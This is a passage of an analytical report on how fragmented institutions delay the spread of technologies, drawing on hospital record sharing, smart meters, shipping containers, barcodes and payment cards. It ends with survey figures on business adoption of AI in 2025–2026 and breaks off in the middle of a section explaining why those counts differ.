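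A centralized project also failed in Denmark. Aanestad and Jensen (2011), in *Building Nation-wide Information Infrastructures in Healthcare through Modular Implementation Strategies*, compared two Danish projects. One tried to make all hospitals structure their records to fit a single national model, and the authorities abandoned it. The other extracted data from the systems hospitals already had and showed it to clinicians elsewhere, and it succeeded. The second project required much less of each hospital before anyone benefited.

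Finland relied more on compulsion. A 2007 law required public providers to connect to a national archive, now called Kanta, which the state social insurance institution runs. Hospitals kept their own systems but had to send copies of their records in a set format. Electronic prescriptions began in 2010 and patient records in 2013, and nearly all public providers had joined by about 2016.

England shows that central purchasing does not overcome fragmentation when hospitals can still refuse to take part. Denmark and Finland suggest that a central decision about how systems connect can work even when many separate organisations choose the products. With GSM, too, Europe agreed on a standard and operators bought their equipment from competing manufacturers. The English programme might have succeeded if it had been more centralised, with a single owner for all the hospitals. The Veterans Administration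 did build one record system for all its own hospitals. But when it tried to replace that system with a commercial one, it had to pause the work in April 2023 after serious problems at the first sites.

Denmark and Finland are weak evidence, however. They have only about 6 million and 5.6 million people, and both pay for most care from taxes, so their hospitals have less reason to hold on to patients. In American health care, a message standard alone might have done little to overcome the commercial motives for not sharing records.

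The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much fragmentation delayed sharing in the United States. Finland's public hospitals already had electronic records when the 2007 law passed, and they took about nine years to share them. Most American hospitals had electronic records by 2015, and ten years later 76% did all four kinds of exchange at least sometimes. Sharing is apparently slow even under a single law and a single archive, but fragmentation has added at least a year or two in America, and probably about five, because independent hospitals are still far behind.

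### Did the records improve care?

In 2005 Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND predicted in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that electronic records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. Their forecast assumed that the systems would be connected. Companies that sold such systems had helped pay for the study.

Savings of that kind have not appeared. Studies of the HITECH programme found that meeting its standards had no effect on spending per patient or on hospitals' operating margins. The evidence on safety is better, but it comes largely from comparing hospitals that had full systems with those that had little or nothing, and the two groups differ in other ways.

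Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) followed hospitals from 2008 to 2013 in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time to Mature*. Each function a hospital already had at the start, such as electronic prescribing, was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. The rate then fell by 0.09 points a year per function as the hospital got used to it. Each function added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year. Hospitals that are improving in general may also buy more software, so these figures probably overstate how much the records helped.

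How a hospital sets up its system also matters. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports on a test in which hospitals enter dangerous prescriptions for imaginary patients and count how many the software catches. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, so the systems still missed about a third. The government certified products before hospitals installed them but, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, never checked them effectively afterwards.

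Sharing electronic records may save money, although adopting them alone did not. In *Does Health Information Exchange Reduce Redundant Imaging?*, Lammers, Adler-Milstein and Kocher (2014) examined emergency departments in California and Florida. Patients who went to a second emergency department soon after the first were less likely to have the same scan again if they were treated at hospitals that had joined an exchange. The repeat rate was 8.7 percentage points lower for CT scans and 13 points lower for chest X-rays, or roughly half the usual rate.

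## Why did smart meters spread faster than the smart grid?

Electricity companies, like hospitals, could install a digital system on their own but needed many other organisations to get its largest benefits. A smart meter records a home's electricity use at least hourly and sends the readings to the company. A smart grid uses those readings, along with other sensors and controls, to match demand to the available supply.

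Power stations have to generate electricity at almost the moment people use it, and companies build enough stations and cables for the few busiest hours of the year. Suppose a driver comes home at 6 pm with an electric car that needs 21 kilowatt-hours by morning. A 7-kilowatt charger takes three hours, so the car will be ready whether charging starts at 6 pm or 2 am. At 6 pm, the car adds as much demand as several homes when the network is busiest, while at 2 am the power stations and cables have capacity to spare.

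Several organisations have to act before the car charges at 2 am. The meter's owner has to record when the home uses electricity. A retailer has to offer a lower price at night, and a regulator may have to approve it. The charger's manufacturer has to let the charger respond to prices, the grid operator has to say when the network is crowded, and the customer has to sign up. Using home batteries and solar panels to support the grid requires much the same cooperation.

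### Meters and prices in the United States

The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities. Fewer than 200 belong to investors, but those serve roughly 70% of customers, and state commissions regulate their prices. Most of the others belong to towns or to their own customers and usually set their own prices.

Smart meters rose from 4.7% of American meters in 2007 to 76.8% by the end of 2023, according to the *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025) by the staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator. But only about 11% of customers were on prices that varied with time. FERC's staff concluded that a lack of meters "may no longer be a primary barrier" to such prices.

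The 2009 stimulus helped start the growth in smart meters. It gave $3.4 billion to 99 smart-grid projects, which installed about 16 million of them. Utilities added 122 million between 2007 and 2023, so the grants paid towards roughly one in eight. Smart meters make up 90% of all meters in Texas and its neighbours but 25% in New England.

Time-varying prices are concentrated in a few places. In 2023, the Pacific states had 7.8 million of the 18.2 million customers with time-varying prices, largely because California's regulator had told the big utilities to make such prices standard for households. National enrolment grew by 2.6 million that year. Consumers Energy in Michigan reported 1.5 million of that increase, which suggests that it moved its customers over together instead of persuading them one at a time.

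Coordinating customers' devices has taken longer still. In 2020 FERC ordered the regional electricity markets to let companies combine many small devices, such as home batteries and car chargers, and sell their output as if it came from one power station. The markets then had to write rules, and state regulators had to work out how utilities would take part. In April 2025 Maryland's regulator gave utilities six months to explain how they would register the devices and share customer information. It held a conference on the answers that December, more than five years after FERC's order.

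Grid operators already do something similar by paying customers, mostly businesses, to use less power at critical times. During a heat wave in June 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., cut demand this way by more than 4,000 megawatts, about 2.5% of its 162,000-megawatt peak. When a substation near Baltimore failed that August, PJM might have had to cut off 1,200 megawatts of demand. PJM says paid reductions and a lower voltage limited the loss to 20 megawatts for 28 minutes.

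### Why utilities can earn more from meters

State regulators usually let an investor-owned utility collect its running costs, the yearly depreciation of its equipment, and a percentage return on the equipment's remaining value. Shareholders' profit comes from the return.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on meters that last 20 years, and the regulator allows a 7% return. The utility recovers the $100 million through depreciation. It also earns $7 million in the first year and a little less each year as the meters lose value, for a total of $73.5 million over 20 years. Part of that pays interest to lenders, and the rest goes to shareholders.

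Now suppose the utility spends $5 million a year on a pricing programme, including explaining it to customers and answering complaints. It recovers the $5 million but earns no return. If the programme removes the need for a new $50 million substation, shareholders and lenders also miss the $3.5 million return that the substation would have brought in its first year.

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this bias toward equipment in 1962. It arises only if the allowed return is higher than what the utility pays for its capital, and economists disagree about how large it is. One reform is to stop a utility's profits from rising with the amount of electricity it delivers. Lo Schiavo (2017), of the Italian energy regulator, lists this among the recommendations of Europe's regulators. The reform removes a utility's reason to fear lower sales, but not its reason to prefer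 equipment.

The bias doesn't fully explain utilities' enthusiasm for smart meters. A utility that installs them no longer has to send people to read meters, and it can keep the savings until the regulator next reviews its prices. Rural cooperatives, which have no outside shareholders, were ahead of investor-owned utilities in adopting smart meters in the late 2000s, probably because their meter readers had to drive so far. The rules on returns therefore explain the weak interest in later steps toward a smart grid better than they explain the spread of meters.

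### A trial in Sacramento

Sacramento's publicly owned utility tested time-varying prices in 2012 and 2013, with help from the stimulus grants. Under one plan, electricity cost 75 cents a kilowatt-hour, several times the normal price, between 4 and 7 pm on up to 12 days each summer. The rest of the time it cost slightly less than normal. The utility randomly assigned households to three groups. It invited one group to join the plan, enrolled another but let households leave, and kept a control group on the old prices. Random assignment kept the weather and the enthusiasm of volunteers from distorting the comparison.

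*Default Effects and Follow-on Behaviour* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20% of the households invited in the trial joined, while more than 90% of those the utility enrolled automatically stayed. On the expensive afternoons, volunteers cut their electricity use by about a quarter, and automatically enrolled households cut theirs by about 14%.

Moving everyone saved more in total. If 20% of households cut their use by 25%, the whole group's use falls by 5%. If 90% cut theirs by 14%, it falls by nearly 13%.

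As a rough estimate, if households account for 40% of PJM's peak of 162,000 megawatts and prices like Sacramento's reduced their use by an eighth, PJM would save about 8,000 megawatts, twice what it got from paid reductions in June 2025. The true figure may well be lower, because Sacramento's summers are hot and dry and homes elsewhere may have less air conditioning to turn down.

Sacramento's utility owns the wires and the meters, sells the electricity, and has an elected board that sets its prices. It made time-based prices standard for households in 2019. In Minnesota, the investor-owned Xcel Energy needed the state regulator's approval for its household plan. The regulator accepted a voluntary version in May 2025, which most households won't join if they behave like those in Sacramento.

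Regulators have good reasons to be cautious. During a winter storm in February 2021, customers of a Texas retailer that charged wholesale prices received bills for thousands of dollars, and Texas then banned such plans for households. A plan like Sacramento's is much safer because it fixes the high price and the number of expensive days in advance. But some people, such as those who are ill at home, can't easily use less electricity on a hot afternoon.

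### Italy's dominant utility

Enel, Italy's former state electricity monopoly, served about 86% of the country's connection points. It began replacing its meters in 2001 without being ordered to, and had nearly finished by 2006 (Stagnaro 2019, *Second-generation smart meter roll-out in Italy*). An Enel director put the cost at €2 billion for 32 million customers, or about €63 each (Gallo 2010, *Italy reaping first-mover benefits of smart meters*). Enel estimated that it saved some €500 million a year, largely by reading meters remotely and catching theft. At that rate, the meters would have paid for themselves in about four years, even if no customer changed how they used electricity.

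Italy's smaller network companies followed when the regulator, then called AEEG, required them to. Slides from the regulator give a target of 95% coverage by 2011. The companies could recover the cost through the metering charge. Italy had installed 36.7 million smart meters by 2011.

Having one dominant owner helped much less with the later steps. From 2010 the regulator moved most standard-tariff households to two price bands, but the prices differed so little that people hardly changed when they used electricity. The first meters also did not give retailers detailed readings promptly, and Enel began replacing them with a second generation in 2017.

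Across Europe, smart meters are much more common than prices that follow the market. *European retail markets for electricity and gas* (2026), by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, found that 66% of household customers in the EU and Norway had a smart meter, while 7% of EU households had prices that followed the market. ACER calculated that switching to such a contract and moving some consumption to cheaper hours would have saved an average household about €120 in 2025, or €10 a month. Many people may sensibly prefer a fixed price and less trouble. Weak demand is therefore part of the explanation, though the Sacramento trial suggests that people who wouldn't sign up for such prices will often accept them if enrolled automatically.

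### Why Germany fell behind

At the end of 2025, Germany had the lowest share of smart meters of any country for which ACER had data. By the end of June 2026, smart meters covered 5.9% of its 54 million metering points, according to a news agency report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Smart Meter*. More than 800 local companies are responsible for installing them, and some have only a few thousand customers.

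German law deliberately exempts most homes from compulsory smart meters. EU rules asked countries to give 80% of consumers a smart meter by 2020 only if the benefits exceeded the costs, and a 2013 Ernst & Young study for the German economics ministry found that for most households they would not. Companies therefore have to install smart meters only in certain cases, such as homes that use a lot of electricity or have a heat pump or a large solar installation. In mid-2025, Bayern Innovativ's *Smart meter rollout with manageable progress* counted 4.6 million compulsory cases, or 8.5% of all metering points, excluding those that only generate electricity. Germany would therefore still be far behind Italy even if every company had met all its obligations.

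Security rules also delayed the start. The Federal Office for Information Security must certify the unit that connects each meter to the outside world, because an attacker who controlled many of them could disrupt the grid. A 2016 law made the rollout wait until three independent manufacturers had certified products, which took until December 2019. In 2021 a court in Münster suspended the office's go-ahead because the certified devices did not meet the legal requirements. Parliament restarted the programme in 2023 with simpler rules. Strict privacy rules also protect consumers, and a cap on what a household pays for its meter leaves small companies with little money to cover their fixed costs.

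These rules are national, so they can't explain the differences between companies. The law required companies to fit smart meters in at least 20% of compulsory cases by the end of 2025. Westnetz, a large network company, had reached 34.8%, while 488 of 813 companies missed the target, according to heise online's *Smart meter rollout*. The newspaper Handelsblatt counted 688 of 814, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Most German operators face fines for failing to meet smart meter quotas*. Almost one in four of the small companies had not installed any.

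In March 2026 the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, opened proceedings against 77 companies that had not started installing smart meters (Bundesnetzagentur 2026). By October, 41 still had none (Jendrischik 2026, *Smart-Meter-Rollout*). In November the regulator imposed penalty payments on 72 companies (Proplanta 2026, *Zu wenig Smart Meter verbaut*).

Slow installation by small companies reduced Germany's smart meter total only modestly. In mid-2025 the 18 largest companies had installed smart meters in 22.1% of their compulsory cases, compared with 16.4% for all companies. If every company had matched the largest, Germany would have had about 264,000 more smart meters, equal to half a percent of all metering points. Over the next year the national figure rose to 26.1%, according to *Smart-Meter-Rollout* (2026), on the FinanzNachrichten site. At that pace, it took about seven months to reach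 the largest companies' mid-2025 level.

Sweden's experience also suggests that the number of companies was not the main problem. Sweden has about 170 local network companies, yet nearly every home had a remotely read meter by 2009 because the law required monthly readings from that year. Germany had more companies than Sweden, but it had a much narrower mandate and a stricter security regime. The cost-benefit study and the certification rules therefore probably explain most of Germany's delay. Fragmentation may also have had an indirect effect, because no German company could equip most of the country on its own initiative, as Enel could in Italy.

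Fragmentation better explains what happens after a smart meter is installed. In a survey for Germany's consumer association, 16% of households had a smart meter that they could not yet use. Among those whose meter did work, 29% had waited more than four months for it to start and 13% more than a year (Hesse, *Smart-Meter-Rollout*, 2026). Since 2024, households that let the network company briefly restrict a car charger or heat pump have had a right to lower network charges. In 2026 the regulator opened proceedings over companies' failure to apply the reductions (Bundesnetzagentur, *Proceedings over failure to implement network tariff reductions for electric vehicles*, 2026).

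The German government is now looking for ways to give network companies a stronger interest of their own in digital technology, according to an answer to parliament published by the Bundestag. Fines can make companies install meters, but it is harder to fine them for not using the meters well.

### The British meters that lost their smart functions

Britain made energy retailers, not local network companies, responsible for installing smart meters. An Enel crew could replace every meter in a street, but a British retailer visits only its own customers, who may switch to another retailer the next year.

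Britain's first generation of smart meters sent readings through systems that retailers had arranged separately, so when a customer switched retailers, the new one often couldn't read the meter. The meter then worked in "traditional mode", and the customer had to read the numbers off the display again. The government had planned a single national network, run by the Data Communications Company (DCC), but it arrived late and retailers kept installing the older meters while they waited. At the end of 2020, 4.5 million of Britain's 23.6 million smart meters were not working in smart mode, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Some of these had stopped because of faults or poor signal rather than a switch.

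The DCC repaired the early meters by moving them onto the national network remotely. The British government's *2024 Q2 Smart Meters Statistics Report* (2024) reports that priority went to meters that had lost their smart functions. Second-generation meters use the national network from the day they are installed and keep working when a customer switches supplier. By the end of June 2026, 3.1 million of 40 million smart meters (8%) were in traditional mode, down from 19%, according to *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026).

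The repair has not solved every problem. Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, says that 1.2 million households with smart meters have not had the accurate bills they expected since installation. More than half of the meters that large retailers installed in homes between April and June 2026 replaced smart meters that had worn out or needed to work with newer communications technology. Retailers must still finish the rollout by the end of 2030. To do so, they would need to install about as many new electricity meters each year as in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Stricter rules for energy retailers as UK smart meter deployment slows* (2026).

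Even with a working meter, a British retailer had little reason to offer cheaper electricity at night. The wholesale market charged retailers for most households according to an average daily pattern of use, whatever pattern the meters recorded. If a customer charged a car at 2 am instead of 6 pm, the retailer's bill barely changed, so it had almost no savings to pass on. Fixing this required retailers, network companies and the market's settlement body to change their systems together. Britain began moving households to charges based on their actual half-hourly use in October 2025, about 14 years after the meter programme started.

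## When does fragmentation stop a technology, and when does it not?

In three of the four cases, one organisation could use part of the technology alone, and that part spread within 7 to 16 years. The parts that needed several organisations came later or still have not arrived. In the fourth case, RCS (the successor to the text message), no operator could use any part alone.

| | Interactive television | Phone messaging (RCS) | Hospital records | Smart grids |
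|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is joint adoption needed? | Not for films on demand, but yes for services that work on any set | Yes | Not for keeping records, but yes for sharing them | Not for meters, but yes for shifting demand |
| Who holds the gate? | Cable operators and film studios | Mobile operators, later Apple | The hospital that has the record, and its software vendor | Utilities, energy retailers and regulators |
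| Who gains? | Viewers and television manufacturers | People who text across networks | Patients, insurers and the next hospital | Customers, because the grid needs less equipment |
| Who may lose? | Operators that rent out boxes | Operators that sell text messages | Hospitals and vendors that keep customers by not sharing | Utilities that earn a return on equipment |
| Is there a bypass? | Yes, internet streaming | Yes, apps such as WhatsApp | Only partly, through patients' own copies | Hardly any |
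| Did a payer or standard-setter step in? | The cable industry's research body, then the FCC | The GSMA, then Google | The government paid for adoption and later wrote rules for sharing | Governments subsidised or required meters |
| What happened, and how long did it take? | Films on demand spread about 10 years after the Orlando trial. After 13 years, OpenCable still had no real retail market. | RCS took 16 years to work between iPhones and Android phones. | Electronic records went from 9% to 84% of hospitals in 7 years. Ten years later, 76% did all four kinds of exchange. | Smart meters took 16 years to go from 5% to 77% of American meters. About 11% of customers have time-varying prices. |

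Users benefited sooner when they could bypass the fragmented institutions. Someone with a smartphone could install WhatsApp in 2010 without waiting for carriers to adopt RCS, but a patient could do little if a hospital didn't send a record.

These four cases can't show which features matter, because a technology that spread easily might have had the same ones. The shipping container, the grocery barcode and the payment card all spread through industries with many independent firms.

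### Three technologies that got through

Ship lines, railways, road hauliers and ports all had to handle the same container, and dockworkers could stop it by striking. Malcom McLean, an American trucking magnate, started the first modern container service in 1956, between Newark and Houston. Loading cost him about 16 cents a ton, against $5.83 for loose cargo, according to Levinson's *The Box That Shrank the World*. Other companies then ordered boxes to suit their own routes. The New York Central Railroad wanted its own design partly so that customers could not send their freight with the rival Pennsylvania Railroad, as Levinson explains in the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018).

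The US Navy started the talks on container standards in 1958 because it feared having to supply troops with incompatible ships and boxes. Port employers agreed in the early 1960s to pay dockworkers who lost their jobs, according to *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (Levinson, 2017). McLean then let everyone use his company's patented corner fittings for free. By 1966, the International Organization for Standardization had agreed on lengths of 20 and 40 feet. This left out McLean's own 35-foot boxes, so his company had to convert some of its ships, according to Invention & Technology's *Evolution of a Box*. Within three years, containerships carried almost all trade across the North Atlantic.

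The barcode required grocery manufacturers and supermarket chains to agree, because scanners and printed codes are useless without each other. Manufacturers wanted a ten-digit code that included their existing item numbers, while shops wanted five digits, which cashiers could key in faster. Working groups argued over this in the 1960s without a result. *Reading Between the Lines* (Gerena, 2014) describes how a committee of ten senior executives with the authority to decide took over in August 1970. Their consultants obtained written commitments from the industry's top executives before the committee announced its plan. The committee settled on a ten-digit code in seven months and chose the symbol in the spring of 1973. No government oversaw the work. According to *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020), manufacturers took part partly because they feared that each big chain would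 otherwise impose its own symbols.

Shops took much longer to install scanners. In 1976, 4,412 manufacturers had registered for barcodes, but shops had made only 78 scanner installations. By 1984 about 8% of American grocery stores had scanners. That share makes the spread look slower than it was, because many grocery stores were small. The committee's consultants had calculated that the system would pay for itself once 8,000 supermarkets, about a quarter of the total, had scanners, and by 1984 there were about 10,000 installations. Most of the delay was probably due to cost, since an early system for a large supermarket cost about $300,000. Six states also required shops with scanners to keep putting price stickers on every item, which removed part of the saving.

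Payment cards needed shops to accept them, shoppers to carry them and banks to settle with one another. In 1958 Bank of America signed up shops in one Californian city, Fresno, and posted about 60,000 unrequested cards to households there. American law kept most banks within one state, so a national card needed many banks. Bank of America began licensing its card to others in 1966, while a rival group formed what became Mastercard. The licensees quarrelled over how to settle purchases made with one another's cards. In 1970 they took over the system as joint owners, and later renamed it Visa. The new organisation set a standard fee for the shop's bank to pay the cardholder's bank on each purchase. Without one, 1,000 banks would have had to negotiate up to 499,500 separate deals. About 16% of American families had a bank card in 1970 and 43% in 1983. Some big shops with their own cards held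 out for years, and Sears did not accept Visa until 1993, but shoppers could use their bank cards elsewhere.

All three agreements were narrow, so ship lines still competed on price and speed, grocers on what they sold, and banks on interest rates and service. The container and the card also had an advantage over RCS, because McLean and Bank of America could each run a useful service before anyone else agreed to anything.

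### A checklist

The seven cases suggest six conditions, each with exceptions, under which fragmentation is likely to stop a technology or delay it for many years.

1. **Adopting alone brings little benefit.** An RCS server was of little use to an operator whose rivals had none. But a barcode was of little use to a lone manufacturer either, and the grocery industry agreed on one in under three years.
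2. **Someone who would lose controls something essential, and nobody compensates them.** Film studios held up TiVo and Netflix for four years by refusing to license their films. McLean, on the other hand, gave away his patents and accepted a standard that didn't suit his ships, presumably because he expected to gain more from a bigger market.
3. **Users have no bypass.** Usually only the hospital that wrote a record can supply it. Swedish households could not choose a different network company either, yet nearly all had remotely read meters by 2009.
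4. **Nobody pays for the joint part.** American subsidies went mostly to installing records, and sharing lagged. In England the government did pay for a shared system, but hospitals could refuse to take it.
5. **The parties have to agree on a great deal.** Denmark's health authorities failed to impose one national model for hospital records, but did get hospitals and family doctors to use standard messages. GSM is the counterexample, since it specified a whole mobile network and still spread quickly.
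6. **The negotiators can't commit their organisations.** The grocery executives succeeded where earlier working groups had failed. The people who settled the container's dimensions were mainly engineers, although they took eight years over it.

The second condition is probably the most useful, because it explains why a technology with determined opponents can still succeed. Port employers paid the dockworkers, who could have closed the ports, whereas TiVo and Netflix could offer the studios nothing that eased their fear of piracy. American record sharing met the first five conditions until at least 2016, and the barcode met only the first. These matches are weak evidence for the checklist, because it was derived from the same cases.

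### How slow is normal?

To judge a delay, we need to know how long technologies usually take to spread. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Their estimates cover 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, cars and the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003.

Records of first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when each country started using a technology from how its use grew. After a technology arrives in a country, its use typically climbs steeply and then levels off towards a steady trend. A country whose curve is still bending sharply when another's has nearly straightened probably started later. Comin and Hobijn used American data to fix the features of the curve that they assumed to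 be the same everywhere, then found the starting date that best fitted each country. For steam and motor ships, the estimated dates were 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method implied that a country had adopted something more than ten years before it was invented. After the researchers discarded those and a few imprecise results, the remaining 836 had an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), puts the average at 45. Lags have shortened steadily for two centuries, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Railways and steamships took about a century to reach half the countries, but PCs and the internet took less than 15 years.

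*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Recent inventions did not always spread quickly. The internet took 6 years, but solar power took 56. Fourth-generation mobile networks took only 2 years, but that figure counts everyone living within reach of a signal, whether or not they used it. Developing economies also used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as rich economies did.

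The earlier sections put the delay from fragmentation at between zero and about 15 years. That seems modest next to an average lag of more than 40 years, though RCS's delay alone was longer than the internet took to reach an average country. These comparisons are rough, because Comin and Hobijn measured when a technology first reached a country, while most of the delays in the four cases happened inside rich countries that already had it.

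The sample also includes only technologies that eventually spread widely. It would leave out interactive television shopping, for example, so the true average wait, counting failures, is longer. The data also don't include how many organisations had to cooperate. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags and differences between countries for 18%, but the difference between steamships and PCs could come from cost as easily as from institutions.

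A technology can spread quickly even when many parties must adopt it together. The internet needed thousands of separate networks to connect, yet it was among the fastest technologies to spread. *Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua 2014) found that shipping containers took 20 years to reach half of the countries in its data, compared with 35 for trucks and 79 for freight railways. Most countries built their first container port after partners accounting for more than 60% of their trade had built theirs. Network effects can make everyone wait at first, but once a standard exists, each new adopter gives the rest a stronger reason to join.

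Building one port was an easy standard to meet, however. Companies were much slower to switch their cargo to containers, partly because switching had a fixed cost. The full effects on manufacturing came only in the mid-1980s, about 30 years after the first voyage, according to Danny Reviews (2015), a review of Levinson's book.

### Long delays without fragmentation

Devine (1983) calculated in *From Shafts to Wires* that electric motors provided about 78% of the power capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. A factory owner could buy a motor without any rival's consent, so the delay needs another explanation. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known one.

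A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts, and the whole system ran all day even if most machines stood idle. The first owners to electrify just replaced the engine with a motor. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and finally put a motor on each machine. The last step saved the most, because a factory without shafts could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. An owner usually needed a new factory to get those savings.

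Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run, and a new electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run but $400,000 to build. Interest and depreciation on the building cost come to $32,000 a year, which brings the new factory's total to $112,000, so the owner keeps the old one until it wears out. Someone with no factory would choose the electric design, because a new steam-powered factory with the same building cost would come to $132,000 a year. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow start of factory electrification mainly to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants".

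Fragmentation may still have played a small part. David and Wright also attribute the final phase of electrification partly to cheaper power from large regional companies, which had largely escaped regulation by individual town governments. Before that, a company that wanted to serve a whole region might have had to deal with many towns. Wages also rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, which made labour-saving layouts more valuable, and the 1920s were a good time to invest. Manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about 30 years of very slow growth.

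The example of the factories suggests a way to tell whether old equipment or fragmentation is slowing adoption. Newcomers adopt the technology immediately while established firms wait if the problem is old equipment, but newcomers are stuck too if it is fragmentation. A brand-new American hospital in 2015 would presumably have had almost as much trouble getting records from neighbouring hospitals as an old one did, which points to fragmentation.

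A firm can also block its own technology. IBM and Microsoft each set up a successful separate group for a new market, IBM for personal computers and Microsoft for the internet. In *Schumpeterian competition and diseconomies of scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson describe how the old and new businesses fought over assets they had to share, such as the company's reputation. Both companies eventually gave the old business control over the new one, crippling it. Someone who saw only the result might have blamed a powerful incumbent outside the firm.

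### How far to trust the checklist

This report covers its four main cases because they stalled or spread unevenly, and choosing cases that way can make an irrelevant feature look like a cause. Suppose that 50 of 100 technologies need joint adoption, and that ten stall in each half. Needing joint adoption then makes no difference to whether a technology stalls. But someone who studied only four of the stalled technologies that needed it would see that need in every case and might blame it. The container, the barcode and the card partly correct for this, but they are famous successes, so including them introduces the opposite bias. A fair test would start with a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

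Such a list would be hard to compile from history. *When Media Are New*, a book about how people adopt electronic media, points out that there are few detailed accounts of failures, partly because those responsible often try to hide the evidence. Whether a technology counts as a failure also depends on when one judges it. Inventors demonstrated the fax machine in the mid-19th century, and it had several false starts before it succeeded. Anyone judging films on demand in 1997 would have called them a failure.

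Seven cases are also too few to test six yes-or-no conditions, which allow 64 combinations of answers. A different list of conditions could probably fit all seven cases just as well.

Another mistake is to call an industry fragmented only after its technology has failed. In 1969 the grocery trade had thousands of independent firms and a record of failed talks, so an observer might have called it hopelessly fragmented. Four years later it had a standard, and people could credit its strong trade associations. Bresnahan and colleagues warn against a similar error, deciding that a firm was well organised because it won. To avoid this, a forecaster should write down in advance which organisations must agree, what each would gain or lose, and whether users could manage without them.

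A framework from health research offers an independent check. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, in *Beyond Adoption*, studied why patients and staff abandon health technologies, or why these never spread beyond a trial. They reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six British programmes for up to three years, with more than 400 hours of observation. They rate seven things as simple, complicated or complex (unpredictable and hard to break into parts): the illness, the technology, its value, the people who would use it, the organisation, the wider setting, and how all of these change over time. Complicated programmes were difficult but possible to establish, while those that were complex in several respects rarely, if ever, became routine.

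The framework supports the idea that obstacles are worse in combination, but the checklist leaves out much of it. One of the six programmes offered video appointments in several clinics of the same hospital trust, all using the same software. Doctors in the young adults' diabetes clinic and the cancer surgery clinic came to hold about 20% of follow-up appointments by video. The clinic for pregnant women with diabetes gave up on video, because patients often had to see several specialists and kept their own notes on paper. Differences between organisations can't explain why uptake varied within one trust. In Norway, 75% of hospitals had adopted remote care in principle, but in 2013 it made up less than 1% of outpatient consultations in the specialties taking part.

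The checklist therefore needs a question before the other six: would people use the technology if every organisation had already agreed to provide it? The answer was probably no for the shopping and games that GTE offered to half a million homes in New England.

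## How fast is AI being adopted, and is fragmentation what holds it back?

Business use of AI is growing quickly, but estimates of how common it is range from 20% to nearly 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what is counted, which need to be understood before anyone can judge whether adoption is slow and, if so, why.

The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is one of the more careful counts. It is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses, completed between 7 January and 21 April. It found that 32% of businesses were using AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Only 14% rated it as highly important or critical to their operations, and 64% had seen no immediate effect on operating costs.

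The US Census Bureau asks employers every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% said they had, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultant Kent Applied. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, which supplies company cards and expense software. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, includes two more American surveys, one of executives by the Atlanta Federal Reserve and one of individuals called the Real-Time Population Survey.

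| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | January to April 2026 | Businesses that use AI | 32% |
| US Census Bureau | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Employers that used AI in those two weeks | 25.0% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | US businesses in its sample that paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |
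| OECD | 2025 | Firms with at least 10 employees that used AI | 20% |
| Atlanta Federal Reserve | November 2025 | Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |

By the Census count, AI adoption rose 7.7 percentage points in a year. Adoption of electronic records in American hospitals rose about 11 points a year while the government was paying for them, and adoption of smart meters rose about 4.5 points a year. AI is therefore spreading at a respectable pace for a successful technology, and mostly without subsidy.

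### Why the counts differ

Suppose a town has 99 shops with 10 employees each and one factory with 1,000. Only the factory uses AI, and only 200 of its staff use it. The town's adoption rate is then 1% if we count firms that use AI, about 50% if we count workers whose employer uses it, and about 10% if we count workers who use it themselves.

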